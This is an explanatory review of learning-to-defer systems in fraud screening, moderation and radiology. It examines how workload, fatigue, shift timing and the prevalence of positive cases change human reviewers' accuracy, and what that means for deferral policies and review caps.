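# Workload, fatigue and capacity limits on human accuracy in deferral systems

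## What a deferral system assumes about its reviewers

In a deferral system, a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. The deferral policy is the rule that picks which cases go to the reviewer. Online merchants use such systems to screen purchases for fraud, and social platforms use them to moderate posts. In hospitals, a model could read the easy X-rays and leave the rest to a radiologist.

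Systems usually defer only some cases because there are too many for people to review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's own figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe fraud teams whose analysts see only the most difficult purchases, perhaps 5% of the total. Coverage, the share of cases that the model decides without a human, is then 95%.

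Most methods for designing a deferral policy treat the reviewer's accuracy as given. If accuracy falls when more cases arrive, the policy changes the accuracy it relies on by deferring cases. The designer then has to decide whether the policy should model that effect or whether capping the number of deferred cases would work as well.

### The standard rule

A model might give a card purchase from a new device a 70% probability of being legitimate, so it would answer "legitimate" with 70% confidence. An analyst who can look up the customer's history gets purchases of this kind right 85% of the time, so the policy should defer to the analyst.

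Now take a chest X-ray that the model checks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The model's confidence that the film is clear is 96%, and the radiologist is right on 93% of films like it. Here the model should keep the case, even though this radiologist is more accurate than the fraud analyst. What counts is the comparison between human and model on the case at hand. In symbols, the policy defers when

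P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

where x is what the model can observe about the case, y is the true answer and m is the reviewer's answer. The left side is the reviewer's probability of being right on this case. The right side is the probability of the model's best answer, with the maximum running over the possible answers.

The rule follows from counting errors. If the model decides a case, the chance of a wrong decision is 1 − max P(y | x). If the reviewer decides it, the chance is 1 − P(m = y | x). The expected number of errors is the sum of these terms, one per case, so choosing the smaller term for each case gives the smallest total. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this for any number of classes. They also allow a penalty c(x) for using the reviewer's time. The reviewer's chance of being correct must then exceed the model's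 by at least c(x) before the rule defers the case.

In 1957, C. K. Chow proposed letting a classifier decline to answer. In the work that followed, declining carries a fixed penalty c, so the model answers whenever its confidence is at least 1 − c, regardless of who handles the declined cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the human's own error on the case, so the model answers when it is at least as likely as the human to be right. They used the term "learning to defer" for training a deferral policy on data about the model's and the human's errors. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor is worse at it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a training objective that an ordinary neural network can minimise and whose exact minimum gives this rule.

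### Where fixed accuracy enters

The reviewer's chance of being right, P(m = y | x), is conditioned only on x. It may differ from case to case, as in the melanoma example, but it does not depend on workload, time or the other cases in the queue. This is the fixed-accuracy assumption. It is weaker than it may sound, since it allows a reviewer to be excellent on one type of case and hopeless on another. It only requires that the same case would get the same quality of decision at the end of a crowded shift as on a quiet morning.

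Madras and colleagues explicitly assume that the reviewer does not change, describing the human as "a fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and Sontag make the same assumption in their statistical model, which draws each of the expert's answers from a distribution that depends only on the case and its true label. The derivation also depends on this assumption, because a designer can decide each case separately only if deferring one leaves the error on all the others unchanged.

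The same assumption also enters through the training data. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires a human answer for every training case, including the many that reviewers would never see in normal operation. Collecting those answers requires extra work, which has its own pace and mix of cases. The accuracy measured under those conditions then goes into the deferral rule as if it were a property of the reviewer.

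A model can include a crowded queue and still assume that workload does not affect reviewers' accuracy. Lykouris and Weng give their review team a limited capacity, meaning the largest number of cases that reviewers can or may handle in a set period, and every post that the policy admits delays the posts behind it. But their reviewers observe the true harmfulness of each post they reach, so crowding slows review without making it less accurate.

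Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, attribute this assumption to "all existing" methods. That is a little too broad, because Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had already let human error depend on the effort available for each case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, attribute it to most systems, which seems right.

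### Four ways in which accuracy can move

**Load** is the number of cases assigned to a reviewer in one period. An analyst who works eight hours has eight minutes per alert if she is assigned 60 alerts, and two minutes if she is assigned 240. Raghu and colleagues write the human's error as f(x, k), where k is the effort spent on case x. If the team has c units of effort per incoming case and the policy defers a share β of the cases, each deferred case can receive c/β units, so halving the share doubles the effort available for each. Their data come from photographs of the eye that several doctors graded, and they measure effort as the number of doctors per image, so the data can't be used to estimate how one hurried doctor performs.

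A coverage target does not hold load steady. At 95% coverage, 2,000 purchases a day produce 100 alerts and 6,000 purchases produce 300.

**Cumulative workload** is the number of cases a reviewer has handled since the shift began. A moderator who has judged 400 posts may do worse on the next one even with ample time for it. That would be fatigue, a fall in performance caused by continued work or lack of sleep. Zhang and colleagues represent cumulative workload with a counter that rises by one when the policy defers a case and stays the same when the model decides. They treat the reviewer's accuracy as a function of this counter. Accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor.

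An accuracy curve gives a reviewer's accuracy at each level of load, cumulative workload or time on shift. One of the curves that Zhang and colleagues use starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. They chose these values for a simulation, following the general pattern in the psychology of fatigue, and did not measure them on any reviewer.

Time of day, or position in the shift, may affect a reviewer's accuracy however few cases she has handled. A radiologist on call at four in the morning may be impaired on her first film. Mou and colleagues capture this by adding a time index to the left side of the rule, which becomes Pₜ(mₜ = y | x). They cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of truly negative cases that readers classify correctly, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Hours worked and cases handled normally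 rise together through a shift, so their effects are hard to tell apart in records. They are easier to separate on slow days, when hours pass but few cases come in.

**Queue composition** is the mix of cases a reviewer sees: their difficulty, their order and the share that are positive (the prevalence). A deferral policy selects cases, so it changes this mix, sometimes by a great deal. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with the rarer class making up 3.21% of the training set. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the test films in that class. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 32 of them positive, and such a policy defers 100. Between 12 and 15 of the deferred films would be positive, so prevalence would rise from about 3% in the whole stream to between 12% and 15% in the radiologist's queue.

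Some of the resulting change in accuracy is simply arithmetic. A radiologist with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right on about 95% of films when prevalence is 3%, and on about 93% when it is 15%, without reading any film differently. This is consistent with the fixed-accuracy assumption, which fails when the surrounding cases change the answer to the same film. Pesenti and colleagues found an effect of this kind among 226 volunteers sorting galaxy images, who did worse on whichever class made up most of their queue.

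### The loop between policy and accuracy

The deferral policy sets the load, the cumulative workload and the queue composition. If reviewer accuracy depends on any of these, the accuracy used in the rule depends on the decisions that the rule produces. For load, let a(d) be the reviewer's accuracy when the policy defers a share d of the cases. The designer puts an estimate of accuracy into the rule, the rule yields some share d, and the reviewer then works at accuracy a(d). The estimate is correct only if it equals a(d). The standard training procedure does not ensure this, because reviewers gave the training answers under whatever load they had at the time.

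Time of day produces no such loop, because the policy does not change how accurate a reviewer is at a given hour. The radiologist is equally accurate at four in the morning whether the policy sends her one film or none, and holding a film until nine does not change how well she reads at nine. The designer therefore needs only a timetable of accuracy by hour, and Mou and colleagues show that the best rule then keeps its old form, with Pₜ in place of P. Cumulative workload is harder to handle. Each deferral affects accuracy on later cases, so Zhang and colleagues have to treat the whole shift as one sequence of linked decisions.

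Suppose a merchant's model is 80% sure of its decision on each of 100 purchases a day. In a pilot with few cases to review, an analyst was right on 90% of similar purchases. Because 90% is higher than 80%, the rule is to defer these purchases to the analyst, and the merchant expects 90 correct decisions a day instead of the 80 the model would make alone. At full load, however, the analyst is right only 75% of the time, so the merchant gets 75 correct decisions, five fewer than with no review. With the same model and purchases, a rule that used the 75% figure would leave every decision to the model.

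Correcting the estimate does not solve the problem, because each audit correctly measures the analyst's accuracy at her current load, but the policy then changes that load and makes the estimate wrong. If the merchant enters 75%, the policy withdraws all 100 purchases and her load falls. The next audit measures her accuracy at 90% again, and the policy sends the purchases back to her.

Suppose, though, that she stays at 90% as long as she receives no more than 40 of these purchases a day. A cap of 40 then gives 36 correct decisions from her and 48 from the model on the remaining 60. The total of 84 is better than deferring everything or nothing. The merchant needs to know only one point on the accuracy curve to set that cap. The example favours caps because the purchases are all alike and her accuracy stays constant up to a known point. If her accuracy fell from the first case onwards, the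 merchant would need to know much more of the curve to find the best cap.

The margin can be far narrower than in this example. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, reports simulations of a policy that deferred 44% of cases. The model was right on 93.05% of those cases, so a reviewer had to be more accurate than that to raise the system's accuracy. With no review, the system was right on 92.7% of all cases. A 95% accurate reviewer raised this to 93.6%, while a 90% accurate reviewer lowered it to 91.3%. The policy minimises cost, and a miss can cost far more than a review, so lower accuracy need not mean a worse result overall. The simulation also sets the reviewer's accuracy by hand and keeps it constant within each run, so it doesn't show whether workload would change a real reviewer's accuracy by five points.

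## Does accuracy fall with workload and hours on shift?

Records of people at work rarely show a drop in accuracy as large as the fraud analyst's, from 90% to 75%. In several large studies, radiologists made more errors on busy shifts or late in long ones, but the increase ranged from about one extra error in 10,000 examinations to one in 100. In the largest study of long reading sessions, mammogram readers showed no clear decline in cancer detection over 200 cases. The bigger drops come from small laboratory tests, especially one that tested people after a night at work.

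Nearly all of this evidence comes from radiology, because hospitals often have a second doctor reread scans, which leaves a record of the first doctor's errors. A fraud analyst who refuses a legitimate purchase may never learn of the mistake. Fraud analysts and moderators may also tire at a different point from radiologists, so the figures below are a guide to how workload and hours on shift can affect accuracy, and roughly by how much.

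### How work can lower accuracy

A reviewer who handles more cases in the same hours has less time for each. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how much time a case needs. In some laboratory tests, readers missed more cancers on chest X-rays when they saw the film for one second than for four, but did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. Accuracy can therefore stay level over a wide range of workloads, then fall quickly once reviewers have too little time per case.

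Reviewers may also spend less time on each case because a long queue makes them hurry. A reviewer with ample time for the day's cases may still speed up when 40 of them are waiting. A deferral policy that sends cases in bursts could cause this even if the daily total is modest. In a study by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues, described in the trade publication Radiology Business, residents (doctors in specialist training) had nearly three times the odds of a miss on higher-volume shifts, and they also made more errors at busy moments. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review, cites a milder estimate, that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of omissions by 25%. For a reader who misses 4% of findings, that would mean missing 5%.

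The vigilance decrement is a failure of attention that occurs when people monitor for rare events over a long period. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. The observers had no backlog to clear, so hurrying cannot explain the decline.

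*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) lists slower thinking, weaker working memory and microsleeps as effects of lack of sleep. Microsleeps last a few seconds, and the person having them often doesn't notice. Slower thinking leads to more errors when time is short, so a heavy workload may reduce a tired reviewer's accuracy more than a rested one's.

Performance also varies with the body clock. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that performance on laboratory tasks generally improves over the day and declines at night, perhaps with a dip after lunch. The mammography workshop that Mou and colleagues cite does not fit this pattern, since specificity was 11 points lower in the late morning than in the early morning. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also report mixed results from studies of whether radiologists are less accurate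 later in the day.

Reading times can help a designer tell whether reviewers are hurrying or short of sleep, because hurried reviewers spend less time on each case, while sleep-deprived ones may spend more.

### Tests before and after work

The largest drop in accuracy comes from an experiment in which 12 radiologists, seven of them residents, read 20 bone X-rays, once at the end of a nine-hour day shift and once at the end of a nine-hour night shift. Fifteen of the X-rays showed a fracture. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report an accuracy score of 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift. The shifts were equally long, so hours worked cannot explain the gap. Hurrying cannot explain it either, because Aquino and colleagues report that average viewing time per case rose from 24.8 seconds after the day shift to 35.9 seconds after the night shift.

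Accuracy falls much less over an ordinary working day. In experiments that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton summarise, Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 readers on 60 bone cases before and after a day of clinical work. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader finds a random film with a fracture more suspicious than a random one without, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. In a second experiment, 44 readers looked for nodules on chest scans. The residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the fully trained radiologists showed no such change. In a third, 20 radiologists who had just worked eight hours detected major fractures as well as 20 rested readers from earlier experiments, with an AUC of 0.945 against 0.944. Experience may offer some protection, though the three experiments also used different kinds of images.

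Such tests contain far more abnormal films than a hospital sees, and the readers know that no patient depends on the answer. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton see reasonable evidence that radiologists behave differently in these tests than in practice. Questionnaires avoid the artificial setting but rely on memory. In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a survey of 661 medical residents, those who slept less than six hours on working days had 1.66 times the odds of reporting a medical error.

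### More cases per shift

The largest study by number of examinations, *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), used a year of records from a teleradiology practice, where radiologists read scans remotely. A quality committee confirmed 4,294 major discrepancies among 2,922,377 examinations (0.15%). Shifts with at least one major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

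This looks like strong evidence that volume lowers accuracy, but a longer list of examinations also offers more chances for an error. Suppose that every examination carries the same small risk p, however busy the shift. A shift with n examinations then contains an error with a probability of about pn, so a shift of 120 examinations is twice as likely to contain one as a shift of 60. Busy shifts are therefore over-represented among the shifts with errors. If μ is the mean number of examinations per shift and σ the standard deviation, the expected average among shifts with errors is

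μ + σ²/μ = 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6 ≈ 121

The observed average was 119. A constant error rate per examination would therefore produce almost exactly the gap that Hanna and colleagues found, so the comparison does not show that radiologists read each scan less accurately on a busy shift.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoid this problem by measuring errors per examination. They studied 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at one American hospital from 2014 to 2020 and found 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. The rate was 1.59 per 1,000 on shifts with 26 or fewer examinations and 2.58 on busier shifts.

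The increase was gradual. When shifts were divided into three groups, the rates were 1.34 per 1,000 for shifts of up to 19 examinations, 1.88 for 20 to 28 and 2.6 for 29 or more, although the difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. When shifts were divided more finely, the rate reached 3.03 for 67 to 90 examinations, then fell to 2.07 on the few shifts above that. These data show no threshold below which accuracy holds steady. The fraud analyst example assumed a known threshold, which would make a cap easy to set.

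Ivanovic and colleagues overstate the effect in two places. They call the rate of 3.03 "226% higher" than 1.34, but it is 2.26 times as high, which is 126% higher. They also write that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%, but going from 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%.

Their method may also exaggerate the difference, because they searched the possible cut-offs and kept the ones that separated the groups most sharply. They did not adjust for shift length, although 40 scans in a six-hour evening shift are a heavier load than 40 in a 12-hour weekend shift. But if busy shifts contain more simple scans, as they think likely, the true effect of volume may be larger than it appears.

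Taken at face value, the difference between the two main groups is one detected error per 1,000 examinations. Completing 1,000 examinations takes about 20 shifts at 52 per shift and 39 shifts at 26 per shift, so the hospital would need 19 more shifts at the lower workload to avoid one detected error. However, quality checks found only a fraction of the errors that occurred.

Radiographers' accuracy at an Australian emergency department did not change significantly as workload rose from one shift to the next. Radiographers there take the X-rays and also write a first comment on what each image shows. Brown, Burck and Neep (2024), in *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, compared 1,152 of these comments with the radiologists' reports. Workload rose by almost half from the night shift to the day shift, and by almost half again from the day shift to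 the evening shift.

But staffing rose too, from one radiographer at night to two by day and three in the evening. If the night workload was 100, it was about 150 by day and 225 in the evening, so the load per radiographer was 100 at night and about 75 by day and in the evening. Each radiographer may therefore have had less to do when the department was busier, which makes this a weak test of how workload affects an individual.

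The sample was also small, with 384 comments in each group. Adding up the paper's hourly counts gives an accuracy of 87% at night, 88% by day and 83% in the evening. The difference between night and evening has a margin of error of about five points, so the data are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of eight points. Brown and colleagues note that accuracy was below 85% in every hour of the day that averaged more than seven examinations. They count a missing comment as a failure, so busy radiographers may have skipped comments instead of getting them wrong.

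### Late hours and nights

Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 images reported by ten radiology residents who were working more than ten hours in a row. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton's summary, major discrepancies rose from 1% earlier in the shift to 2% in the final two hours. *Errors in Radiology*, a later review, adds that 29% of all errors fell in the last two hours of the 12-hour night shifts. If the work arrived evenly, the error rate in those two hours would be about twice that of the first ten, which is consistent with the rise from 1% to 2%.

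Hanna and colleagues also found that errors were concentrated late in the shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. The average error came nine hours in, whereas errors spread evenly over a ten-hour shift would average five hours in. How much of this pattern reflects falling accuracy depends on how many examinations radiologists read each hour and how long their shifts were. Working many days in a row made no significant difference. According to the trade site Health Imaging, the researchers caution that a teleradiology practice probably handles more overnight and urgent scans than most departments and is a quieter place to work.

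Overnight work has a statistically clear effect on accuracy, but the effect can be tiny. Aquino and colleagues cite major discrepancy rates for X-rays, ultrasound and CT of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. With enough examinations, even one extra discrepancy in 10,000 is unlikely to be due to chance. For MRI and CT angiography, which images the blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate was more than 50% higher than the daytime rate, a difference of eight discrepancies in 10,000 examinations.

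| Comparison | Errors per 1,000 | Relative increase | Extra errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ultrasound and CT, day against overnight | 1.3 and 1.4 | 8% | 0.1 |
| MRI and CT angiography, day against overnight | 1.5 and 2.3 | 53% | 0.8 |
| Brain and spine scans, up to 26 a shift against more | 1.59 and 2.58 | 62% | 1.0 |
| Residents' reports, earlier against last two hours | 10 and 20 | 100% | 10 |

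The studies define errors differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. It is also unclear whether the absolute or the relative increase in errors carries over to deferred cases. The rates in the table are averages over all examinations, nearly all of which radiologists get right, while a deferral policy selects the hard ones. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 10% of deferred cases and the model would be wrong on 12%. If a heavy load adds one error per 1,000 cases, the reviewer's error rate rises to 10.1% and the policy should not change. If it multiplies errors by 1.62, the rate rises to 16% and the model should keep the cases.

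The overnight figures hint slightly at multiplying, or worse, because the more complex scans had the larger increase on both measures. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton raise the related concern that radiologists might tire faster if AI removed the straightforward normal cases and left them with more difficult ones.

Some smaller studies with high baseline error rates find little effect of the hour. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 993 overnight CT and MRI reports, collected over three weeks at a British hospital, with senior doctors' readings the next morning. The two differed in 14.5% of cases. The rate was 14.8% before 2 a.m., 14.1% from 2 a.m. onwards, and 14.8% in the busiest hour, which had 135 scans over the three weeks. A doubling of errors late in the night would have been clear in these data, but an increase of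 two or three percentage points could have gone undetected.

In the Finnish study *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023), two experts reread 1,006 X-rays of injured limbs without seeing the original reports. The original readers had missed a finding on 6.7% of the X-rays and reported one that was not there on another 3.2%. Errors did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night shifts.

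Emergency doctors in Glasgow did somewhat worse at night. York, Jenkins and Ireland (2019), in *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time*, reviewed 2,947 ankle X-rays and found 18 major discrepancies between midnight and 8 a.m. An even rate would have produced 12, but the difference could be chance. The increase was clearer for minor discrepancies between 8 p.m. and midnight, with 29 found and 15 expected.

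Other hospitals have recorded fewer errors at night. In one analysis that Aquino and colleagues describe, pediatric radiologists had their lowest error rate between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though that shift had the highest volume per radiologist-hour. Their error rate was highest in the evening. Selection may explain part of this, since people who are naturally alert late adapt better to night work and may be more willing to do it.

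Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, studied 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital. Senior colleagues made clinically relevant corrections to 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports, a difference that could be due to chance. In both shifts, they corrected fewer reports from the second half than from the first, and those differences were statistically significant.

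| Period | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 10:59 | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| 11:00 to 15:59 | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| 20:00 to 1:59 | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| 2:00 to 7:59 | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Performance was better in the second half of each shift, which was also quieter. This suggests that load mattered more than hours on shift. Load cannot be the whole explanation, because the first periods of the day and night shifts were about equally busy but their correction rates differed by six points.

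The checking may have varied. Senior radiologists corrected the reports during their own shifts, so at four in the morning a tired junior's report went to a senior who had also been up all night. If the senior missed more errors, the correction rate would fall while the real error rate rose.

### Long sessions without a break

Laboratory studies of the vigilance decrement have shaped working rules beyond radiology. Airport baggage screeners get a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who examine cervical smears get one every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the decrement in Medline, but only four took place in real working conditions.

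One was the wartime radar report. In another, 16 radar operators watched live air traffic with simulated aircraft mixed in, and their detection did not decline. The third compared baggage screeners on their usual 20-minute turns with others who could continue for up to an hour and take a break when they chose. Both groups caught the same share of simulated weapons and other threats. Baggage screening is the task most like a moderation or fraud queue, because screeners judge one item after another and few are harmful.

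The fourth study followed 148 Norwegian radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases after a break, cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women (5%) and false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). The data did not include cancers the radiologists missed.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could measure missed cancers among 1,069,566 women screened in England because they also counted cancers found within three years after screening. The 360 readers worked at their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers caught) changed significantly as readers went through 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them more than two hours.

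The estimate does not rule out a modest decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. If the trend was steady, the odds at the lower limit would fall by about a fifth over 200 cases, or 40 steps of five (0.994^40 ≈ 0.79).

False alarms clearly declined. The readers called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.69% at the hundredth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 women. Average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds over the same 200 cases. The readers sped up without a measurable loss in detection, so shorter reading times alone are not proof that a reviewer is doing worse.

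In half of the data, two readers went through the same batch in opposite directions. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so the order of the women does not explain the decline. The decline also appeared when the researchers looked at sessions of each length separately, which means it does not come from mixing quick readers with slow ones. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the callback rate went most of the way back up.

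The readers set their own pace, which limits how far the result applies to other queues. Readers who felt tired could stop, so the later cases come disproportionately from those who felt able to go on. A fraud analyst who must clear each alert within minutes has less freedom to stop when tired.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers became more reluctant to call a woman back, rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Early in a session they called back many women with minimal signs, so they missed few additional cancers when they became stricter later. The same shift may have led to more missed cancers in Norway. Radiologists there avoided about 50 false alarms for every cancer they no longer detected, so their overall accuracy rose while they found fewer cancers. The standard deferral rule counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so it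 would treat this change as an improvement. An accuracy curve for such a task therefore has to track sensitivity and specificity separately.

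## How the mix and order of cases affect accuracy

The English mammogram readers who called back fewer women as a session went on had probably become stricter without getting better at recognising cancer. Even rested reviewers with plenty of time can become stricter because positive cases are rare. A reviewer's chance of catching a fraudulent purchase then depends on how many of the others in her queue are fraudulent. The deferral policy determines which purchases enter her queue, so it affects how strict she is.

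### Discriminability and the cut-off

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell positive cases from negative ones and how readily she calls a case positive. Suppose each purchase gives a fraud analyst evidence of fraud that can be expressed as a number. For legitimate purchases, the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For frauds, they follow an identical curve centred on d′. This distance between the curves is her discriminability. She calls a purchase fraudulent when the evidence exceeds her cut-off.

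A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cut-off of 1 catches 84% of frauds and wrongly stops 16% of legitimate purchases. If she raises the cut-off to 2, she catches 50% of frauds and wrongly stops 2% of legitimate purchases. Her sensitivity, the share of frauds she catches, falls by 34 percentage points, although she can tell frauds from legitimate purchases as well as before.

An auditor can work out both quantities from a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the standard formulas for their mammogram readers:

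d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion c is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and a higher c means a stricter reviewer. Over a long session, the readers' c rose without a matching change in d′.

A reviewer who searches an image also has to decide when to stop looking. In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour, people stop sooner when targets are rare and also raise their cut-off for reporting one. Stopping sooner may be the smaller part of the problem, since faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detected cancers in the Norwegian screening data.

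### Missing what is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

People also miss more targets of a rare type, even when the same set contains more common types. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed common, rarer and very rare targets in the same set, volunteers missed 11%, 25% and 52% of them respectively. An analyst whose fraud queue contains many stolen cards could therefore still be likely to miss an unusual scam.

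In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, researchers describe having volunteers look for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one, and about 40% when 2% did. Showing someone 20 weapons takes 40 bags at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower, so the longer task could explain some of the difference.

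*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large shift, while their d′ showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished.

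The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an American hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms there, 27% against 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

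The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, calling a woman back could not lead to a needless biopsy, and this alone could have lowered the radiologists' cut-off for recall. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. A test that varied only prevalence would be hard to run, because radiologists in the clinic would notice at once if even a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

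A stricter cut-off also doesn't fully account for the extra misses. The laboratory results imply a d′ of about 1.8, at which radiologists with a 20% false-alarm rate should miss about 17% of cancers. In the clinic they missed 30%, which implies a d′ of about 1.4. With only 50 cancers, the gap in d′ could be due to chance, or radiologists could have been more hurried or less attentive in the clinic. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most low-prevalence misses to inattention. If they are right, asking reviewers to be less strict would help less than keeping them engaged.

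Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. At low prevalence, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many fraud analysts and moderators rarely learn whether they were right, so laboratory figures may overstate how strict they become.

Without feedback, the shift can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people widened their idea of a category when its members became rare. A moderator who sees few hateful posts might start to flag milder ones. This would also fit the results of volunteers who sorted galaxy images and did worse on whichever class was more common. Designers therefore can't assume the direction of the effect when reviewers sort cases without learning the correct answers.

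### When a longer queue catches fewer frauds

Suppose a merchant's model ranks 1,000 purchases by risk. The purchases include 85 frauds, 60 of which are in the top 200. The merchant can send the analyst all 1,000 purchases, or send only the top 200 and let the model approve the rest. Fraud prevalence is 8.5% in the longer queue and 30% in the shorter one.

The analyst has a d′ of 2 in both queues and enough time for every purchase. She knows roughly how common fraud is in her queue but does not see the model's scores. If she wants to make as few errors as possible, she should call a purchase fraudulent whenever fraud is more likely than not. At evidence x, the fraud curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the legitimate curve. Fraud is the likelier explanation when this ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. Taking logarithms gives her best cut-off:

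cut-off = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the curves. The second is zero when half the cases are frauds and grows as frauds become rarer.

| | Top 200 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds in the queue | 60 | 85 |
| Best cut-off | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Share of frauds caught | 72% | 43% |
| Frauds caught | 43 | 36 |
| Legitimate purchases stopped | 11 | 13 |
| Share of her decisions that are right | 86% | 94% |
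| Errors by model and analyst together | 53 | 62 |

The analyst does five times as many reviews but catches seven fewer frauds. A fraud among the top 200 has a 72% chance of being caught in the shorter queue and a 43% chance in the longer one. The drop comes from the change in the purchases around it, not from fatigue or lack of time. A merchant who measured the 72% rate in a pilot and assumed it would stay the same would expect her to catch 61 of the 85 frauds.

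If an audit counted only correct decisions, she would appear to have improved from 86% to 94%. Most of that gain comes from the 775 legitimate purchases among the 800 the merchant added.

Purchases further down the ranking are less likely to be fraudulent, so when the merchant chooses how many to send, he also chooses the prevalence of fraud among them. He can limit the effect on accuracy by telling the analyst which purchases come from the top 200. She could then use one cut-off for those and a stricter one for the other 800, and would catch 49 frauds in total.

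The result also depends on what each error costs. If a missed fraud costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best cut-off is lower by ln(k)/d′. With k = 10, she would now catch more frauds in the longer queue (71) than in the shorter one (57), although her sensitivity would still fall from 96% to 83%.

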